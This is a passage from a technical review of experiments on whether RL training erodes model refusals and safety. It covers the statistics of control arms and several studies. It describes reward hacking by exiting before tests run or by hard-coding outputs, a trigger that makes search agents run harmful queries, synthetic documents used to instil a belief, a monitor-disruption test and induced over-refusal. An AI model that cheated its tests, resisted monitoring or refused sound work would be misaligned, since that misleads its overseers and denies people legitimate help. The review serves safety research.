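If the format-only arm had ended at 81%, one point above the task-reward arm, the 95% interval for the difference with five runs each would have been −4.8 to 6.8 points. Rewarding the model for solving the task might still have caused nearly 7 points of the refusal loss, almost half of the total.

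An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference is small. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to check whether the difference is above the negative margin and the other to check whether it is below the positive margin. Both succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the two margins.

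With a margin of 3 points, the five-run comparison does not show equivalence, because its 90% interval, −3.7 to 5.7, extends beyond ±3. With 40 runs per arm and the same averages, the interval would be −0.5 to 2.5, and the arms would count as equivalent. If two arms truly have the same refusal rate and a standard deviation of 4 points, a team needs about 31 runs per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence with a 3-point margin, or about 12 with a 5-point margin.

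The team should record the equivalence margin before training and base it on the decision the study will inform. For example, the margin could be the smallest loss of refusal that would delay a release. A result can be significantly different from zero but too small to matter. With few runs, the result is often neither significantly different from zero nor clearly within the margin, so the experiment is inconclusive.

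### A placebo ladder from agent training

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, used a similar chain of controls to explain why a group of agents improved. Wang trained Qwen3-4B agents with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Alongside the RL update, Wang also trained them to describe what they would observe next. The agents' success rate rose, which might suggest that they had learned a useful model of their world.

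The controls replaced the true descriptions with less informative text. The table gives success rates from the first seed, measured late in training and in a final test of 140 games.

| Added update | Success late in training | Success in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Compute replay: an extra pass over the same rollouts | 48.9% | 48.6% |
| Random tokens: unrelated words without the description format | 61.5% | 67.9% |
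| True targets | 69.3% | 68.6% |
| Unrelated words in the description format | 73.4% | 87.1% |
| Shuffled targets: true descriptions moved to other steps | 76.0% | 81.4% |

Extra computation contributed almost nothing late in training. Training on random words added about 12 points to the baseline, and adding the description format brought a further 12 to 14 points, even though the descriptions were wrong. True descriptions produced lower scores than shuffled ones. Wang concludes that the extra update acted as a regularizer and that the content of the descriptions added nothing. Another control replaced the added gradient with random noise and reached only 43.2%, so the model needed some text to learn from, though the text did not have to be correct.

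The sizes of the steps are much less certain than their order suggests. Going from random tokens to true targets added 7.8 points late in training but only 0.7 in the final test. Wang trained the true and shuffled versions with three seeds each, and the late-training scores were 69.3%, 63.5% and 50.0% for true targets and 76.0%, 60.4% and 48.9% for shuffled ones. The averages, 60.9% and 61.8%, are almost identical, but the 95% interval for their difference is about ±28 points if the runs are treated as independent. Pairing runs with the same seed narrows it to ±13, because the seeds ranked in the same order in both arms. True targets could still have helped by as much as 12 points, so these runs don't show that the two versions are equivalent.

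The evidence that some added text helps is firmer. The six runs with shuffled or unrelated descriptions averaged 66.2%, while three baseline runs averaged 46.7%. The difference is 19.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 34.

The attribution also changed with model size. With Qwen3-8B, training on the true targets ended with zero success in two of three seeds, while the third reached 85.0% in the final test. The single run with shuffled targets reached 79.3%. Correct content may therefore have been harmful in the larger model, but a comparison of three runs with one is weak evidence.

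Another comparison in the study is closer to a random-reward control. When Wang added a reward for accurate predictions to the task reward, success fell from 49.5% to 1.0%. When random numbers with the same variance replaced the prediction scores, success was 23.4%. Subtracting these rates would attribute 26 points of the loss to noise in the reward and 22 to its content, but each condition had only one run, and the subtraction hides a difference in behavior. The agent given the prediction reward settled into repetitive, predictable behavior and never recovered, whereas the agent trained with random numbers performed poorly but didn't get stuck. Researchers studying refusal could miss a similar difference if they compared only rates and never read the responses.

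All of these scores measure task success. They show how a series of controls can overturn a natural explanation, but not how the same updates would affect refusal.

### Result patterns and the conclusions they permit

In the table, "equivalent" means two arms passed an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance. "Lower" means the 95% interval for the difference, calculated across runs, excludes zero.

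| Result | Conclusion it permits | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-reward arm lower than the untrained model | The pipeline or the measurement changed | Compare the weights and relabel the saved responses before interpreting any other arm |
| Random arm equivalent to the constant arm, task arm lower | The loss depends on which responses the reward favors | Train a format-only arm |
| Random arm equivalent to the task arm, both lower than the constant arm | Uninformative updates are enough to cause a loss of this size | Try a KL penalty, a lower learning rate or fewer updates |
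| Random arm lower than the constant arm, task arm lower still | Updates and reward content both contribute, in shares that depend on the scale | Run the two-by-two design if the number of runs allows it |
| Format-only arm equivalent to the task arm, both lower than the random arm | Payment for layout is enough to cause the loss | Repeat the arm with refusals counted as valid |
| Format-only arm lower than the task arm | The format-only reward penalizes refusals more, or payment for success offsets some of the damage | Compare the advantages that refusals received in each arm |
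| Task arm lower than the random arm at equal steps, equivalent at equal drift | Reward content matters mainly by moving the model farther | Limit drift and measure refusal again |
| Task arm lower than the random arm at equal steps and at equal drift | Reward content also affects what the model loses as it moves | Examine which kinds of request changed |
| Interval includes both zero and a loss that would matter | None | Plan a new experiment with more runs |

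## What published safety experiments show about reward content and training

Published studies reach different headline conclusions about whether RL makes a model less safe, but their results are closer than those conclusions suggest. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that RLVR on mathematics and code leaves safety intact, whereas Yang and colleagues report that RL for search weakens it. Neither study includes a random, constant or format-only arm, so their results don't show how much of any change came from the reward.

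### A theorem about reward and safety

Cho and colleagues start from a simplified picture of a language model. Given a prompt, the model picks a path $r$, which could be a line of reasoning or a refusal, and then writes tokens that follow it. Each path has a fixed chance $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a fixed chance $s(r)$ of being safe. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between the reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the new probability of a path is

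$$p^*(r)=\frac{w(r)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]},\qquad w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}.$$

The safety rate then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]},$$

where the subscript "ref" means an average over the original model's paths. Safety falls if the paths that earn the reward are less safe than the others. If reward and safety are statistically independent, it doesn't change at all. Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed reward achieves this independence by paying nothing outside its own task. A mathematics checker gives zero to every response to a request for a bomb recipe, so $w$ is the same for all of them.

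This argument treats each prompt separately, so it assumes that training can change the answers to mathematics problems without affecting responses to other prompts. The theorem therefore excludes the spillover that refusal studies are designed to measure. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so training on mathematics can also change responses to harmful requests. The training data contain no such requests, so the program never computes a reward or a KL penalty on them, and nothing in the objective keeps those responses from changing.

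The theorem also describes only the end point of training. A random reward gives every path the same $g$, so the theorem predicts no change in safety. Like Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, it leaves out clipping and noise. If a model trained on random rewards lost refusals, that would show that the theorem doesn't describe training in practice.

For prompts where independence fails, Cho and colleagues prove a worst-case limit on the change in safety:

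$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s]\big|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(p^*\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is another measure of how far the path probabilities have moved. The limit is very loose at the settings used. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, a path that always succeeds gets $e^{10000}$ times the weight of one that always fails, so the optimal policy virtually never takes failing paths. If a share $p$ of the original paths succeeded, the limit on the fall in safety is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. At a 90% success rate, it allows safety to fall by 33 percentage points. At 50%, it allows a fall of 100 points, the largest possible.

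### Harmful responses after RL on mathematics and code

The experiments are more informative than the bound. Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models, three public and three of their own, with the Qwen2.5 models that training started from. Five of the six were trained on mathematics and one on code, most with GRPO. The researchers tested the models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. A scoring model rated the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4, and the HarmBench classifier labeled each response harmful or not.

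Averaged over models and prompts, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1), while the harmfulness score hardly changed. For two models trained instead on worked reasoning examples, the share of harmful responses was 24.8 percentage points higher than for their starting model. Cho and colleagues conclude that the verifiable reward was responsible for protecting safety.

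The results differ between kinds of starting model, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the HarmBench results on the largest collection, 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset.

| Starting model | RL training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% | −24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% | −10.0 |
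| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% | +5.8 |

The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already answered most harmful prompts harmfully before training. Harmful responses increased in all four other runs, by 2.8 points on average. The three instruction-tuned models matter most for a study of refusal, and the largest of them, the 32B model, went from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest prompt collection. Accounting only for the sampling of prompts, the 95% interval for that increase is about 3 to 9 points. The four smaller collections show no such rise for this model, but its rate over all 1,418 prompts still goes from 9.8% to 13.8%. This was one training run, so the rise could be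 due to the random seed, but the result is still hard to describe as preserved safety.

RL on mathematics may also have done no harm because it changed the model so little. The 32B model scored 81.6% on MATH-500 before RL and 82.2% after, and it got one more question right out of 30 on the 2024 AIME. The two supervised models that started from the same checkpoint scored 53.3% and 60.0% on that exam, compared with 16.7% for the RL model. They had clearly moved much further from the checkpoint, and Shenfeld and colleagues' evidence suggests that a model that drifts further forgets more. Without a comparison at equal drift, the gap in safety can't be attributed to the verifiable reward. The supervised models also trained on different problems, with long written solutions to copy, so nearly everything about the training differed.

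Two of the study's comparisons each appear to change only one factor. The first compares GRPO with REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method without GRPO's group average, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Cho and colleagues call the difference slight, which is fair for the 0-to-4 score, but the HarmBench rates differ by 14.6 percentage points. The second compares the code model with a mathematics model trained from the same starting point. This is the closest the study comes to varying reward content, but the training prompts changed too, and the rates of 14.9% and 17.1% are too close to distinguish with 1,000 prompts and one run each.

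Neither scoring model measures refusal. HarmBench doesn't count vague or very short responses as harmful, so a failed attempt to help with a harmful request counts as safe. The tests also contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't measure over-refusal. The design only shows how several finished models behave, so it can't separate the effect of reward content from the effect of the update process. These results would look the same if the two effects were large and opposite.

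### Search agents that keep refusing until something makes them search first

Yang and colleagues used PPO and GRPO to train instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3B to 32B parameters to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward combined the three components listed in the table.

| Rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, valid tags | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, invalid tags | 0.8 |
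| Wrong answer, valid tags, right answer among the search results | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, valid tags, right answer not found | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, invalid tags | 0.1 |
| No answer, invalid tags | 0 |

Valid tags have to include a search, so searching is rewarded even when the answer is wrong, and a plain refusal gets no reward. A format-only arm is therefore particularly relevant. But models seldom refuse trivia questions, so training may have included few refusals to penalize.

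The safety test used harmful requests from four public collections. A judge model rated, from 0 to 100, how firmly each model refused and how harmless its answer and each of its search queries were. These ratings are not percentages of requests. On a sample of 100 requests, the judge's refusal ratings correlated at 0.88 with human ratings.

The RL models refused direct requests about as firmly as the models they started from did. They often declined and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the crime. Yang and colleagues then used a trigger, either a short instruction or a few words placed at the start of the response, that made the model search before it could decline. The ratings fell sharply, and the RL models went on to make a series of harmful searches.

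The paper's introduction gives the loss of search safety as up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama relative to the instruction-tuned models, but the underlying scores show that both figures compare a model with itself under two prompts. Adding the trigger lowers the RL-trained Qwen's score from 72.3 to 22.7 and Llama's from 37.5 to 11.4. Measuring the effect of training requires comparing the trained and untrained models under the same prompt.

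The paper reports scores for that comparison in separate places. In the next table, the RL columns are averages over local and web search. With the trigger, they are also averaged over the four versions that don't include a ready-made refusal.

| Model and rating | Before RL, no trigger | After RL, no trigger | Before RL, trigger | After RL, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, refusal | 93.8 | 91.8 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
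| Llama 3B, refusal | 97.5 | 97.2 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 7B, search safety | not reported | 68.5 | 37.0 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3B, search safety | not reported | 39.4 | 22.5 | 17.7 |

On these figures, the trigger causes most of the safety loss, with or without RL. Training accounts for a loss of roughly 5 to 7 points in search safety and no loss of refusal. The comparison is rough because the pre-RL scores may average a different mix of triggers. Yang and colleagues' graphs show the RL models falling further on all three ratings, and they report larger losses of search safety under GRPO than under PPO. They also tracked GRPO checkpoints over 200 steps and found that search safety under the trigger declined while question-answering improved. RL training therefore probably does reduce safety, but the effect is much smaller than the headline figure.

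Each of the 16 configurations used a single seed. Yang and colleagues argue that agreement across all 16 serves as replication. That agreement makes a chance result unlikely, but it doesn't help identify the cause, because all 16 used the same reward.

### A reward penalty that restored safer searches

One set of runs in the search study changes the reward, though no arm removes the information from it. Yang and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful searches from harmless ones. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a search during training fell toward the harmful end of that direction. All the training questions were ordinary trivia. After 200 steps, the Qwen model's search safety under the trigger was 39.7, slightly above its score of 37.0 before RL.

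Changing the reward therefore changed how safely the model searched, which suggests that reward content can matter. This isn't evidence that the original reward caused the loss, because a penalty on harmful-looking searches would discourage harmful searching whatever had produced it, including noise.

As a control, Yang and colleagues repeated the training with a random direction in place of the harmful one, and safety didn't recover. This was not equivalent to a random-reward arm, because none of the 30,016 training searches pointed toward the random direction. The penalty was therefore always zero, and the model trained on the task reward alone. With the harmful direction, Qwen's penalized searches had an average projection of about 0.04, which the weight of 16 turned into a deduction of about 0.64 from a maximum reward of 1. Shuffling these penalties among the rollouts would have tested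 whether a disturbance of that size helps regardless of its target.

The penalty runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01, ten times the value in the main experiments. That stronger pull toward the original model might have restored safety by itself. If the inert random-direction run used the same settings, as seems likely, its failure to recover safety counts against that explanation.

### Why both results can hold

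| | Cho and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A correct answer or working code | A correct answer, valid tags and useful search results |
| Training prompts | Mathematics or coding problems | Factual questions with a search tool |
| KL coefficient | 0.0001 for 7B and 0.001 for 32B, in their own runs | 0.001 in the main runs |
| Harmful requests at test time | Asked directly, with no tool | Asked with a search tool, with and without a trigger |
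| What the test measured | Harmfulness of the response | Refusal, answer safety and search safety |

The difference in tests explains most of the apparent conflict. Both studies found little change when they gave the model a harmful request without a trigger. Cho and colleagues had no tool or trigger in their tests, so they couldn't have seen the loss that Yang and colleagues describe. A mathematics model might also do worse than its starting model if something made it begin working on a harmful request before it could decline.

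A stronger KL penalty doesn't explain the better result for mathematics. The KL coefficient in Cho and colleagues' own 7B mathematics runs was a tenth of the one used for search, and at 32B the two coefficients were equal. Coefficients from different training programs aren't strictly comparable, because the penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the advantages and the number of steps, but there is no evidence here that it constrained the mathematics models more.

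The rewards may matter too. A habit of searching for exactly what the user asked is much more useful for carrying out a harmful request than a habit of working through equations. Yang and colleagues favor this explanation, arguing that rewarding correct answers encourages searches that mirror the question, which conflicts with the earlier training to refuse harmful requests. This is plausible, and a random-reward run would test it. If a model rewarded at random for its searches became as likely to make harmful ones as a model rewarded for correct answers, the content of the reward would not be the reason.

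The studies also started from different kinds of models. Yang and colleagues used instruction-tuned models that refused nearly everything in the test, so they could only detect a fall in refusals. Half of Cho and colleagues' runs started from models without instruction tuning.

### The same RL with and without a way to cheat

Work on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, provides a cleaner change of reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. In the exploitable version, a program could still pass by exiting before the tests ran or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The system prompt described both tricks. Neither trick worked in the robust version.

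Before the RL, some of the models had also trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. This belief was meant to let a model learn to cheat on tests without becoming worse in other ways. Jose and Stastny measured the wider effect with a misalignment score, the average of ten components. Eight came from Petri, a tool in which one model plays out scenarios with another and a judge scores the transcripts. The other two gave the model a chance to frame a colleague or to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it.

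The monitoring test, Monitor Disruption, is a poor measure of the RL's effect because models trained on the documents already scored about 0.9 on it before any RL, compared with almost zero for the original Llama. The scores below exclude it.

| Starting model | Before RL | After RL on exploitable tests | After RL on robust tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | not reported |
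| Llama with synthetic documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.334 |

In the models with documents, RL on exploitable tests raised misalignment by 0.134, and RL on robust tests raised it by 0.036. The two arms had the same starting weights, coding problems and algorithm, with four runs each. They rewarded different programs, so comparing them gives evidence about the effect of reward content. About 0.098 of the increase, or nearly three quarters, appeared only when cheating was rewarded. In the original Llama, learning to cheat added 0.033, so the effect of the same reward depended heavily on the starting model.

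The robust arm isn't a matched random reward, and it may have involved far fewer updates. If the tests stayed wrong after the fix, honest programs would fail along with the attempts to cheat. Nearly every group would then score zero throughout, making the robust arm effectively a constant-reward run. Jose and Stastny don't report how often it earned a reward or how large its updates were, so the 0.098 might include some effect of updating itself. They report that the exploitable arm stopped learning once almost every rollout cheated, because the advantages vanished, and that misalignment leveled off at the same point. That would be expected whether the misalignment came from the content of the reward or from updating itself.

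Better evidence against a pure update effect comes from runs in which the system prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable. Those models cheated, so they must have received substantial updates toward it, yet in the original Llama their misalignment stayed close to that of models that never cheated. A long series of updates was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, which depended on what the model learned and the context in which it learned it. However, the prompts differed, and one of the two permissive prompts worked unreliably in the models with synthetic documents.

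Jose and Stastny's comparison of the exploitable and robust arms has weaker statistical support than others in the paper. They tested whether cheating models with the documents were worse than cheating models without them, treating each run as one observation, and got a p-value of 0.016 with Monitor Disruption excluded. They report no such test for the exploitable and robust arms. With four runs in each arm, an exact two-sided test could not give a p-value below 0.029.

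None of these results is a refusal rate. Two of the Petri components are close, since they score cooperation with a user's harmful aims and with harmful instructions in the system prompt, and some scenarios involve requests for help with weapons or drugs. But the published averages combine these scores with scores for deception and other faults, so a model could reach 0.432 and still refuse the same share of plainly harmful requests.

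### A placebo that taught the model to reject everything

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) reports the effect on refusals of an arm called a scrambled placebo. The weights changed in two stages and the scrambling affected only the first, so the arm is not the random-reward control its name suggests.

Yin aimed to teach Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to reject claims that the evidence doesn't support, such as a causal claim that ignores a confounding factor. In the main arm, Yin used supervised fine-tuning on 1,063 prompts paired with good answers, then 60 steps of GRPO in which a judge model rewarded the right choice between accepting a claim, rejecting it and asking for more information. The placebo arm had the same two stages, but Yin shuffled the answers in the fine-tuning data so that each prompt was paired with an answer to a different prompt. For GRPO, Yin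 shuffled only the order of the prompts, so the behavior that earned a reward on each of the 1,063 prompts was unchanged.

So the placebo paid the real reward to a model that had learned from mismatched answers.

| Model | Correct rejection of bad claims | False refusal of sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 25% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning model, no special training | 10% | 28.5% |
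| Correct answers, then GRPO | 100% | 1.1% |
| Shuffled answers, then GRPO | 5% | 91.1% |

A "refusal" here means treating a claim as unsupported, not declining a harmful request. An automatic judge produced the false-refusal rates, and Yin warns that such judges are unreliable on this material. The judge counted 56.2% of the placebo arm's responses to bad claims as correct, while models in two later rating sessions counted 5%. The jump in the false-refusal rate from 8.9% to 91.1% is probably too large to be due to judge error alone, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

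Yin interprets the result as showing that broken prompt-answer pairings train the model to reject rather than to judge. This is probably because shuffled answers still carry information. If most of the training answers are rejections, most prompts still come with a rejection after shuffling, and the model learns to reject whatever it sees. Random rewards within a GRPO group don't create this bias because their average push is zero, whereas a shuffled supervised dataset consistently pushes the model toward the most common kind of answer. The two controls share a name but have almost opposite effects, so a large change in Yin's placebo is no reason to expect one from random rewards.

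Sixty steps of the correct reward evidently didn't repair the damage. With four rollouts per prompt and a 91.1% rejection rate, all four would reject a sound claim 69% of the time, leaving GRPO few reward differences to learn from. The GRPO stage was also too short to cover every training prompt once. In the main arm, the model already rejected every bad claim after fine-tuning, so GRPO had nothing left to improve, and Yin makes no claim about its separate effect. The design can distinguish the effects of correct and mismatched demonstrations, but it can't separate the effect of reward content from that of RL updates.

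### The state of direct evidence on refusal

None of these four studies trains a model with a random, constant or format-only reward and then measures how often it refuses harmful requests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* comes closest, because it rewarded output structure and found that this led to over-refusal. But its training prompts were safety questions, on which refusing was a common way to earn the reward. Coding and search tasks don't offer that route to reward, so training on them could easily reduce refusals instead.

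Abstention on factual questions is sometimes offered as a substitute for refusal, but a drop in abstention can easily be misattributed to RL. Among the models that Tu and colleagues compared, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, a 32B model trained with RL for reasoning left 63, and a model from the same family with only supervised training on reasoning examples left 76. Nearly all of the drop can therefore occur without any RL reward, although a comparison of only the first two models would have suggested that RL caused it.

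The mathematics experiments can't replace the missing control arms either, because nobody scored those models on harmful requests. The search experiment would suit the missing control well, because its code is public and its reward is simple. Its GRPO version samples five responses per question, so a permuted arm would only need to shuffle the five final rewards before computing the advantages. If search safety under the trigger then stayed near the 37 that Qwen scored before RL, the loss would depend on which responses the reward favored. If it fell to about 30, the updates alone would be enough to explain the loss. With a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the team would need about seven runs in each arm to detect this 7-point gap reliably.
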